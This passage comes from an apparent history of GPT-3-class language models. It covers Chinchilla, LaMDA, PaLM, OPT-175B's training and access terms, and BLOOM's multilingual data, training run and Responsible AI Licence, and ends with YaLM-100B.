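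Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that adjustments to the model are small by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, however long the training. If they measured a model early in its schedule, the learning rate was still high, and the loss was worse than if the schedule had ended there. Short training runs therefore looked less effective than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, most with more than 500 million parameters, while many of the models Kaplan and colleagues used had fewer than 100 million.

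The results implied that Gopher was far too big for the compute DeepMind had spent on it, and that the best model would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That was about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly one for Gopher and fewer than two for GPT-3.

Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, 7.6 points more than Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. This was already above the score forecasters expected for June 2023. On 62 tests from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent for Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 on all eight tests in the table above.

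Chinchilla was an imperfect test of the theory because DeepMind had also switched to a better method of adjusting the parameters and corrected the rounding mistake, and both changes probably helped. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two large models to compare. They also warn that Chinchilla's longer training gave it more chances to see test material, though they consider this less of a concern for MMLU and BIG-bench. But DeepMind had predicted from its smaller experiments that a model of Chinchilla's size would win at nearly 200 times the largest of the nine compute levels, and it did, by a wide margin.

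DeepMind also kept Chinchilla's weights private, but other developers could use the finding to build better models that were cheaper to run, without using more compute to train them. The finding also made text more valuable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens, while all of MassiveText held about 2.3 trillion.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 to 1 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Some developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio specifies, because a small model is cheaper to run.

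### LaMDA, Google's private chatbot

Google announced its chatbot LaMDA on 18 May 2021 at I/O, its annual conference for developers. Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021) describes a demonstration in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet in one conversation and a paper aeroplane in another. The audience could watch the demonstration but could not use LaMDA themselves.

The technical details followed in January 2022, when *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of models, the largest with 137 billion parameters. Earlier chatbots had usually learned from conversations alone, but Google trained LaMDA on public conversations and ordinary web pages, so the underlying model could do other tasks too.

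The amount of compute used to train LaMDA is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens, which implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Thoppilan and colleagues report 57.7 days of training on 1,024 TPU chips. If the chips ran at 56.5 per cent of their peak speed of 123 trillion operations a second, the total was about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Both figures exceed Cottier's threshold, so LaMDA counts as a GPT-3-class model, although Cottier thinks the underlying model was probably worse than GPT-3 overall.

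Google's researchers rated LaMDA's replies on three criteria. First, a reply had to be sensible, specific and interesting. Specificity mattered because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70 per cent for being sensible. Second, a reply had to be safe, which ruled out harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Third, an authoritative source had to support any claim it made about the world.

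Adding parameters to LaMDA improved its conversation much more than its safety and accuracy. The researchers therefore paid people to talk to the model and label its replies, then fine-tuned it on the labelled conversations. The finished system wrote several possible replies, discarded those it scored as unsafe and chose the best of the rest. It could also check facts with a search tool, a translator and a calculator. These changes improved conversation quality, safety and accuracy, but LaMDA's replies were still less safe and less well supported by sources than those written by people.

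Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper, had left Google by the time it appeared. According to later press accounts, they had wanted Google to release the chatbot and left because it would not. They founded Character.AI, a start-up that opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on a project related to LaMDA, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" the company withheld LaMDA and other language models. Turc admitted that this could sound like public relations, but said that every manager above Turc had been genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands.

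### AI Test Kitchen

Google eventually let some members of the public try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. It announced the app in May 2022 and began admitting people on 25 August. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that people had to request access and that Google would start with small groups in the United States. In October, Google extended the trial to New Zealand, again gradually. Google (2022) said it wanted people to learn about the technology and give feedback.

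Even those who got in could not use LaMDA freely. 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* lists three demonstrations. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to imagine exploring it. In another, the user named a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation about dogs.

OpenAI had recommended the same kind of restriction to its API customers, but they could design their own applications, while Test Kitchen users could use only what Google had prepared. Google collected feedback from the trial but gave other companies nothing to build on. Three months after the trial began, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could discuss almost any topic and had no waiting list.

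### PaLM

On 4 April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3 and nearly eight times as many as Chinchilla. A model of that size passes Cottier's threshold after training on only 31 billion tokens. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) say in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU chips, more than it had used for any previous model.

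The chips that trained PaLM reached 57.8 per cent of their theoretical speed, compared with about 38 per cent for EleutherAI's. One reason was that PaLM ran the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B did. Google published a description of PaLM but, unlike EleutherAI, did not release its model's weights.

PaLM did better than every earlier large model, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English tests. It also solved 58 per cent of a set of school arithmetic word problems when Google's researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt, each showing the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The previous record was 55 per cent, set by a version of GPT-3 that had trained on 7,500 such problems and could use a calculator. Children aged 9 to 12 averaged about 60 per cent.

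Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to pass GPT-3, compared with seven for DeepMind. Google announced PaLM 22 months after the GPT-3 paper, so Cottier assumes that Google had a working model for some time before announcing it.

Laboratories like Google had the resources to build a GPT-3 equivalent sooner. Turc told Cottier that they could clearly have done so even before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Cottier concludes that Google had paid less attention to making language models bigger.

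Narang and Chowdhery announced PaLM without offering a way to try it. They wrote that anyone who wanted to use such a model would first have to study its risks for the intended task, and that researchers were still working on safeguards against malicious use.

### Megatron-Turing NLG and an early Claude

In October 2021, two months before DeepMind disclosed Gopher, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG. The model had 530 billion parameters, and training it on 270 billion tokens took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly three times as much as GPT-3. The companies did not publish its weights.

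Megatron-Turing NLG was larger than Gopher but only 0.2 to 3 points ahead of it on three tests of common sense. Chinchilla, with less than a seventh as many parameters as Megatron-Turing NLG, then beat it on four of the five tests in the table that have scores for both. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model the size of Megatron-Turing NLG needed about 11 trillion training tokens, 40 times as many as it got.

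Microsoft had little commercial need to offer its own model to outsiders because it was about to start selling access to GPT-3 under its exclusive licence. Nvidia made its money from chips, and it had published software for training large models, which encouraged other developers to buy its chips. Releasing a finished model for free might have reduced that demand, since some developers would no longer have needed to train their own.

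Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, gives a different reason for holding back. It says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began selling access in March 2023, when by its own account Claude was no longer so far ahead of publicly available models. Anthropic wrote this explanation afterwards and did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot check how far ahead it had been. Still, the explanation is more believable because Anthropic was a young company with no older business to protect, and it gave up a chance to be first to market.

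### Why they held back

DeepMind had no product that needed Gopher. OpenAI and AI21 Labs sold access partly because they needed the money, whereas Alphabet funded DeepMind, which described Gopher as a tool for its own researchers. Gopher would also have been expensive to offer. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would have filled the memory of seven of the largest A100 chips. Rae and colleagues tried to make their models cheaper to run, for instance by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 7.1 billion, but the smaller model was clearly worse.

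Concern about misuse, unlike the lack of a product, explains why DeepMind also refused to give other researchers the weights. It is compatible with publishing so much about the training, because only a well-funded laboratory could use those details to train its own model, while a spammer could have run a finished copy on rented chips. Concern about misuse doesn't explain as clearly why DeepMind didn't disclose the model's existence for a year. DeepMind gave no reason for the delay, though some of that time must have gone on testing, since the paper covers 152 tests.

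Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people who got their answers from a chatbot might have searched less. If Google withheld its models to protect that income, it had little reason to say so, and the lack of documents mentioning this motive proves nothing either way. But Turc said that Google was very sceptical of putting generative models "even in its own internal products", where they could not have taken business from search, which suggests that Google distrusted the models themselves.

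Google's concern for safety is hard to separate from its concern for its reputation. If LaMDA gave dangerous advice or invented a fact, it could harm the user and embarrass a company that people relied on for accurate information. Thoppilan and colleagues had measured these weaknesses and found that they remained after fine-tuning. AI Test Kitchen's narrow demonstrations reduced both risks.

In February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. Google had probably not solved LaMDA's problems with safety and accuracy by then. But ChatGPT had made it riskier to wait, and had also shown that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, so mistakes were less of a threat to Google's reputation.

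## OPT-175B: Meta's reproduction of GPT-3

By spring 2022, researchers outside the big laboratories could pay to query GPT-3 or Jurassic-1, but they could not look inside either model. The largest dense language model they could freely download was EleutherAI's, with 20 billion parameters. On 3 May, Meta announced OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta said no company had previously opened a model of that size to the wider research community, according to Dawn's *Facebook-owner Meta opens access to AI large language model* (2022).

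In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) call replicating GPT-3 their "primary goal". They argue that researchers need the weights to find out why large models produce biased or abusive text and how to prevent it. They also think the whole research community should decide what counts as harm, which it cannot do while only a few rich laboratories have models to study.

Their other argument was environmental, since it would take a lot of energy for every group that wanted a model like GPT-3 to train its own. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training OPT-175B caused 75 tons of carbon emissions, compared with published estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher. The estimates use different accounting methods, and Meta's own total roughly doubles when it includes trial runs and downtime.

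Publishing the model also made Meta more attractive to young AI scientists, who were scarce, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date*. Unlike OpenAI, Meta was not selling access to a language model, so publishing one did not put any sales at risk.

### Copying the recipe

Meta's team stayed close to GPT-3's published design, partly because a design that had already worked was less likely to fail. Like GPT-3, OPT-175B has 96 layers, represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers and reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time.

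One difference is the activation function, a simple rule that the model applies to numbers inside each layer. Meta used the simplest common one, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

f(x) = max(0, x)

GPT-3 used a smoother activation function than OPT-175B. According to *Lessons from OPT logbook*, a reader's notes on Meta's records, the team had tried a smooth function called swish but could not get it to work well with numbers stored in two bytes. Meta also set the highest learning rate at 0.00012, twice GPT-3's, and used batches of 2 million tokens, compared with about 3.2 million for GPT-3.

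The training text differed more, since OpenAI had never released its own. Meta combined books, stories and news articles from the data behind RoBERTa, an earlier model, with eight of the 22 sources in EleutherAI's Pile and a large archive of Reddit discussions. The team judged some of the Pile's other sources unsuitable, and found in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that some made training less stable. It kept only the longest chain of replies in each Reddit thread, which cut that archive by two-thirds. It also removed near-identical documents, which were especially common in the Pile.

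The finished collection held about 180 billion tokens. Meta planned the learning rate over 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, so the model probably went through the text about 1.7 times, though some accounts give 180 billion tokens as the amount of training. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 300 billion tokens would take 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches GPT-3 and is well above Cottier's threshold.

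### Thirty-three days of work in two months

Meta trained the model on 992 A100 chips, ten times as many as EleutherAI had. Each chip permanently stored only a slice of the model. Just before a layer ran, the software copied the missing slices from other chips, then deleted them afterwards. It also divided the arithmetic within each layer among several chips, using code from Nvidia's Megatron. The chips averaged up to 147 trillion operations a second, 47 per cent of their theoretical maximum.

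*OPT-175B*, a web page of technical notes on the model, gives Meta's own count of the training compute as 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is higher than the figure above, probably because Meta's software, like Inspur's, repeated some calculations to save memory. About a thousand chips running at full speed would have needed 33 days. The run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Susan Zhang, who led the initial planning, has said 56. The chips were therefore making progress only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. Cottier estimates that the whole project took about 78 days from its start to the finished model.

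Broken hardware explains part of the gap. Over the two months, the engineers restarted training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted it automatically more than 70 times. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 servers in total, although the run needed only 124 at a time, assuming the usual eight chips per server.

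The model itself also kept going wrong, and the loss sometimes shot up and did not come back down. One warning sign was a steep fall in the scaling factor that the software used to preserve small numbers. Many of the adjustments calculated during training are so tiny that a two-byte number rounds them to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divided the results by the same factor afterwards. It reduced the factor whenever a result was too big to store. If the factor fell almost to zero, the numbers in the calculations were growing out of control.

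The team noticed that when the loss jumped, the scaling factor tended to collapse and the last layer's output values surged at about the same time. To recover, it went back to a checkpoint from when the factor was still at least 1, lowered the learning rate and resumed training, looking for a starting point from which those values would shrink rather than keep growing. Early in the run, it also put a tighter limit on the size of each adjustment. The high initial learning rate may have contributed to the trouble, but Meta never tested this by training the same model at GPT-3's rate.

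Some repairs failed. The engineers switched to a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor sometimes rescued the run. A newer version of Megatron, installed partway through, improved stability and speed. Zhang and colleagues could not afford to repeat the run without each change, so nobody knows which ones were necessary.

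### What the logbook records

Meta published its notes on all this in a 114-page logbook, in which the engineers on call wrote down what had happened and what they had done about it. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, quotes several entries. One is about money:

> Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged.

A node is a server. At that price, a failure that nobody noticed for eight hours overnight would waste $20,000, so someone had to watch the run through Christmas and New Year.

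Another entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". A server had failed, and an engineer was putting the job back in the queue under a new label. A third, "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", means someone swapped out two servers by hand through the control panel of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

The 12 in "12.52a" refers to the twelfth series of runs. The team had started run 11 at full scale but abandoned it after seeing serious problems on its graphs. Before that, a bug in the code that divided each layer's arithmetic among chips had wasted several test runs. The team had about a thousand chips for three months, and each full-scale attempt took weeks, so it could not make up for such losses by testing more settings. Settings that worked on small models did not always work on large ones either, so the team relied mostly on what other laboratories had published.

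Very little of this work involved new ideas about language models. The engineers had to work out whether a broken server, a bug or a bad setting had caused a strange graph, and then decide how much finished training to throw away. Rethink Priorities puts the core team at 11 people, and the paper credits ten of its 19 authors with training and monitoring the largest model. Papers on earlier models had usually left out the details of such work. By publishing them, Meta shared some know-how that otherwise moves between companies only when people change jobs, although readers still needed a large cluster to make much use of it.

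### How close the copy came

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tests, following Brown and colleagues' prompts as closely as they could. The table shows the results for prompts that contained no examples.

| Test | OPT-175B compared with GPT-3 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande | About the same | Scores still varied from test to test |
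| ARC Challenge (school science) | Worse | – |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | Worse | Meta could not reproduce GPT-3's published score through OpenAI's API |
| WiC (whether a word means the same thing in two sentences) | Better | Meta thought GPT-3's published score looked questionable |
| BoolQ, CB and WSC (yes-or-no questions, implication and pronouns) | Unclear | Scores for both families of models rose and fell erratically with size |

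Some of the tests in the last group provide little evidence about the models. CB has only 56 questions, so one answer changes the score by almost two points. On BoolQ and WSC, both models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer.

Cottier's replication test has three parts. OPT-175B meets the first, since Meta trained it from random parameters. It nearly meets the second, an identical architecture, but strictly fails because its activation function is different. It only just meets the third, an average score within 2 per cent of the original's. Meta left MultiRC and WiC out of its averages because one seemed to favour GPT-3 unfairly and the other OPT. That was reasonable, but it means the narrow pass depends on which benchmarks are included.

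How OPT compares with GPT-3 depends partly on how the examples in the prompt are handled. Learning from a few examples was GPT-3's most important new ability. According to the text of the OPT paper, OPT and GPT-3 models did this about equally well on average, but according to the chart's caption, OPT lagged behind. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their way of running the tests differed from OpenAI's.

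OPT-175B closely copied GPT-3's design and came near its scores on standard tests, but this did not establish that the two models were equally capable. Readers of Cottier's study pointed out that users found OPT-175B much worse in practice. Cottier conceded that it probably should not have counted as a successful replication, and in January 2023 added a note that it was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. Even so, Meta had shown that a team of about a dozen could train a model of GPT-3's size from published methods in under three months, for much less than OpenAI had spent.

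When Meta announced OPT-175B, OpenAI had already replaced the original GPT-3 with InstructGPT as its default model just over three months earlier. OPT-175B did not follow instructions well. When given one, it tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also repeated itself and got stuck in loops.

### Conversation, bias and abuse

The Reddit discussions in the training data probably also help to explain why OPT-175B was surprisingly good at conversation. On a test in which a model has to keep up an invented personality, it predicted the next words almost as well as BlenderBot 1, Meta's earlier chatbot, which had trained on that kind of conversation. Zhang and colleagues wondered whether the test material was in their training data. They searched for the first conversation in the test and did not find it, then tried a version of the test that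 its creators had never made public, and the model did just as well.

OPT-175B was also better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.81 with a few examples in the prompt, compared with 0.67 for Davinci, the GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API.

But OPT-175B was also more likely than Davinci or PaLM to produce toxic text when the researchers had each model continue 10,000 sentence openings, 25 times each. In another test, which paired sentences that expressed a stereotype with ones that did not, OPT-175B chose the stereotype 69.5 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for GPT-3. It was more biased than GPT-3 on most subjects, but less biased on religion. On a second test of stereotypes, the two models scored almost the same.

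Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to the unmoderated Reddit text in Meta's training data. They also note that OpenAI may have added safety controls to the API that the original GPT-3 lacked, so some of the gap could reflect OpenAI's later work rather than Meta's data. Meta left OPT-175B unfiltered because it wanted a replica of GPT-3, and called the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

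### The release

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) set out different access terms for different model sizes. Anyone could download seven smaller models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Meta promised a 66-billion-parameter version soon, and that model has a public page on Hugging Face, *OPT 66B*. If Meta trained it on 300 billion tokens too, the training took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That would make it a GPT-3-class model that anyone could download, though Cottier does not list it as one.

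People had to apply to Meta to download the 175-billion-parameter model. Meta invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The form asked for an applicant's organisation, earlier publications and intended use. Meta AI says in *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (26 July 2022) that it gave priority to people with relevant publications, a matching institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link.

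Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people might qualify, with a range of 200 to 3,000, and that Meta could approve all of them within a year. This was a guess based on the number of language researchers at leading universities, not a count of downloads. According to Meta's July post, more than 4,500 people and institutions asked for access in the first 12 weeks, and Meta granted it to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. An entity might be one researcher or a whole department, so these numbers do not give an exact approval rate. They suggest that Cottier's central estimate was the right order of magnitude but probably too low, because Meta had already approved two-thirds of that number and was still admitting people.

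Approved applicants still needed the hardware to run the model. Meta's software could run it on 16 of Nvidia's older V100 chips, far fewer than training had taken but more than most people had. The README for *Metaseq*, Meta's training code, also pointed users to Alpa, a separate project that could run OPT-175B on several other older chips. By October 2022 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, was offering a public API for OPT-175B, so people without Meta's approval could at least send text to the model.

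Applicants proposed to use the model for purposes including protein design, mathematical proofs, content moderation and translation between languages with little written text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, by Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, examined checkpoints from throughout the training of OPT models of different sizes. It found that models that predicted text equally well overall were improving on much the same tokens, whatever their size. The study needed the weights and could not have been done through an API, but several of its authors had worked on OPT, so it is weak evidence of what the release made possible for outsiders.

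### Research use only

Meta published most of OPT's training code as open source, under the permissive MIT licence. It licensed the models, even the small ones, only for non-commercial research, and could revoke the licence. News coverage often called OPT open source, as The Decoder did in its headline, but the models did not meet the usual definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, which requires a licence to permit any use, including business use.

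Other critics argued that few researchers would benefit from the release, according to BINUS University's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022), which also says that the path to commercial use was unclear. By July, several hundred institutions had received the weights, which partly rebuts the first criticism, but most requests had not yet led to access.

Meta said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse and to let researchers measure the model's weaknesses before companies put it into products. It said it would gather feedback from the researchers before considering any wider use. Manual screening could plausibly keep the largest model away from spammers, at least until someone passed on a copy. The licence did much less to prevent misuse, because a spammer could download the 30-billion-parameter model without applying and ignore the terms. It mainly constrained law-abiding companies.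 A start-up that wanted to build a product on a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022 still had to rent one from OpenAI, AI21 Labs or another seller.

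## BLOOM and YaLM: large models anyone could download

On 23 June 2022 the Russian technology company Yandex announced YaLM-100B, and on 12 July an international research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM. Anyone could download either model without applying and use it commercially.

| | YaLM-100B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 176 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 366 billion |
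| Compute (six operations per parameter per token) | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training hardware | 800 Nvidia A100s for 65 days | 384 Nvidia A100s for 117 days |
| Human languages | English and Russian | 46 |
| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Responsible AI Licence |

### BigScience and the Jean Zay grant

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the two French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris with almost 2,700 GPUs. They discussed what AI researchers could do with the machine and soon settled on training a model with about 100 billion parameters, according to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*. Companies were training most models of that size in private. The organisers wanted people outside those companies to help decide how to make one, and then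 to study it.

In February 2021, BigScience applied for 5 million hours of computing. The grant was worth an estimated €3 million, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). In GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022), a French minister credits the country's AI strategy for the result and expects companies to build new applications on BLOOM. Hugging Face also stood to gain, because it charged customers to run models on its servers.

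The project began with French laboratories and companies, then opened to researchers from other countries. More than 1,200 people eventually registered, though many did little. Akiki and colleagues could trace at least one contribution to each of 308 participants in 38 countries. The training depended on a much smaller group. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to it and paid for the infrastructure that the grant did not cover.

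Participants divided into working groups on subjects such as data, engineering, testing and law. There were 10 groups at first and 30 by the end. They tried to make decisions by consensus, mostly in writing, because it was hard to find a meeting time that suited participants on every continent. They wrote an ethical charter and adopted the final version through a questionnaire, so that people with no time for the debates could still have a say.

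The supercomputer's timetable made consensus harder. The training text had to be ready when the machine became available, so some people were collecting data while others were still working out the rules for handling it. Communication sometimes failed too. BigScience published some of BLOOM's first test scores without the testing group's approval, and had to withdraw them because they were wrong.

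### Choosing and gathering the text

BLOOM's training text, called ROOTS, was a 1.6-terabyte collection of 498 smaller datasets. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that they started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers. On the advice of language communities, they then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family of African languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages of the Indian subcontinent. Finally, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. The final list of 46 languages includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Japanese or Russian. For the 13 programming languages, the team followed DeepMind's selection for AlphaCode, a model that writes programs.

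English supplied 30 per cent of the text, Chinese 16 per cent, French 13 per cent, and Spanish and computer code 11 per cent each. The mixture was far more even than GPT-3's, but most of the 46 languages had very little text. The Niger-Congo languages together supplied about 0.4 gigabytes, less than 0.03 per cent of the total. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, had only 170 kilobytes, the length of a short book.

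On a standard 100-point measure, BLOOM scored 45 for translating English into French but only about 1 between Swahili and Yoruba. It translated well from Galician even though that language was not in the training data, apparently because Galician is so similar to Portuguese.

Volunteers found 252 sources, many of them at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. They also picked hundreds of websites by hand. This wasn't enough for a model of BLOOM's size, so they took 38 per cent of the collection from OSCAR, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl.

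The team then used automatic filters to remove spam and garbled text. They wanted to keep anything that people had written for other people, whatever its subject, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language. Le Scao and colleagues were wary of lists of banned words, such as those Huawei and Inspur had used. In another project, a list meant to remove pornography had also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

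BigScience paid unusual attention to the people who owned the text or appeared in it. Volunteers asked for permission where they could, such as from the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late in the process so they could treat each one differently. They removed social security numbers and other personal details they could detect in the OSCAR text. They also designed an international network of organisations to hold data under agreements with its owners, but did not have time to set it up fully before training began.

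These commitments limited what BigScience could publish. It released 223 of the 498 datasets and invited researchers to apply to study the full collection. More than half of the datasets were not freely available, although Solaiman classifies BLOOM as fully open.

### Training BLOOM

BLOOM, whose design was close to GPT-3's, had 70 layers and represented each token as a list of 14,336 numbers. The team chose the model's size and shape after running smaller experiments, described in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, 2022).

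One change was to how the model keeps track of word order. GPT-3 adds information about a token's position to its list of numbers before the first layer. BLOOM instead adjusts the attention score, which determines how much one token influences another, according to the distance between them:

adjusted score = original score − k × distance

Each layer calculates attention in 112 parallel parts. The value of k ranges from almost 1 in the first part to 1/256 in the last, so some parts concentrate on nearby words while others take in more of the passage. In the team's tests, this made training smoother and improved the results.

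The team also gave BLOOM a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, five times the size of GPT-3's, so that words in languages other than English would not break into too many pieces. It wanted BLOOM to need at most about 10 per cent more tokens per word than tokenizers designed for a single language. Of the six languages it checked, only Arabic missed the target, at 13 per cent.

The engineers first spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's older V100 chips. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, they failed completely because the loss kept rising out of control. They blamed their two-byte number format, which cannot hold anything above about 65,000, so even the result of 300 × 300 is too large.

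Jean Zay's new A100 chips supported another two-byte format, bfloat16, which can hold far larger numbers but keeps fewer significant digits. The team used it for most calculations but made the adjustments to a four-byte copy of every parameter, which avoided the rounding problem DeepMind had with Gopher.

Training of BLOOM began on 11 March 2022 on 48 servers with eight chips each, with four more servers in reserve. The engineers split each copy of the model across 48 chips, so there were eight copies in all (BigScience, 2022). At best, the chips reached half their theoretical speed.

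One or two chips failed each week, but the spare servers took over automatically and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours. The loss jumped only once and soon recovered. Meta's engineers, who used the older number format, had a much harder time training OPT-175B.

ROOTS contained about 341 billion tokens, and the team planned to go through it once. Later in March, DeepMind published its finding that large models needed far more text. It was too late to choose a smaller model, so BigScience added 25 billion tokens of repeated text. BLOOM still saw only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what DeepMind recommended. The total compute was:

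6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This was almost a quarter more than GPT-3's. The run ended on 6 July, after about 1.08 million chip-hours. GENCI puts the training at 5 million hours, but that matches the amount requested in the original application, which also had to cover trial runs and tests.

Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the electricity for the final run caused 25 tons of carbon emissions. That is about a third of their figure for OPT-175B, even though BLOOM used more energy, because France's electricity is largely nuclear. Manufacturing the equipment and powering it while idle brought their total to 81 tons.

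BigScience published checkpoints from throughout BLOOM's training run, along with five smaller versions of the model. It later released BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions in many languages.

### The Responsible AI Licence

BigScience released BLOOM's code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, but wrote a different one for the weights. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces the full text. Users may run, alter and pass on the model free of charge, but they must not use it to:

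- break the law
- exploit or harm children
- spread false information in order to harm people
- spread personal information that could harm someone
- publish text without saying that a machine wrote it
- defame or harass people
- impersonate people
- make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
- discriminate against people because of their behaviour or personality
- discriminate against people because of legally protected characteristics
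- manipulate vulnerable groups in ways likely to cause harm
- give medical advice or interpret medical results
- assist with justice, policing, immigration or asylum, for example by predicting who will commit a crime

An ordinary open-source licence could not include these bans, because it must permit any use. BigScience (2022) says in the licence's preamble that it wanted open access but felt responsible for preventing harm, such as racial discrimination. It based the bans on its ethical charter and on BLOOM's known weaknesses, such as writing false statements that sounded factual, which would be dangerous in medical advice.

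Some of the bans also cover harmless uses. Someone who drafts a blog post with BLOOM has to label it as machine-written, even if the post is accurate and deceives nobody. When yjernite, a BigScience member, invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one reader expressed "a serious concern" about this rule.

The restrictions also bind later users. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or an altered version, or offers either through an API, must include the restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the next user and supply a copy of the licence. The same applies to a new model trained to imitate BLOOM's output. Without that rule, a company could train a close imitation of BLOOM and ignore the restrictions.

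After the release, people often asked whether BLOOM was open. The people who wrote its licence insisted that it was, because anyone could use and redistribute it, as they explain in Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. They then published a general version of the licence for other developers and put "Open" in its name. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a later licence based on BLOOM's, states that it is not open source.

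The restrictions would be hard to enforce. BigScience would first have to discover that someone was misusing the model on a private machine. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigScience had no practical way to disable an offline copy. Meta could revoke its licence for OPT-175B, whereas BLOOM's licence describes its copyright permission as irrevocable and has no clause that ends it when a user breaks the rules.

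It is also unclear who would sue over a breach, because the licence is an agreement with "the participants of BigScience", a loose group of volunteers and company employees. The licence relies partly on copyright, and it is not settled whether copyright protects weights, because they are the output of a calculation. Like Meta's terms for OPT, the restrictions are more likely to influence established companies than anonymous spammers.

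### YaLM-100B, the first to arrive

Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, already used smaller YaLM models in its search results and its voice assistant, Alice. It trained YaLM-100B as a company project, without a public grant or the hundreds of outside contributors that BigScience had. The training data was 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text, about a quarter of it from EleutherAI's Pile, according to Analytics India Magazine. The model's Apache 2.0 licence lists no forbidden uses.

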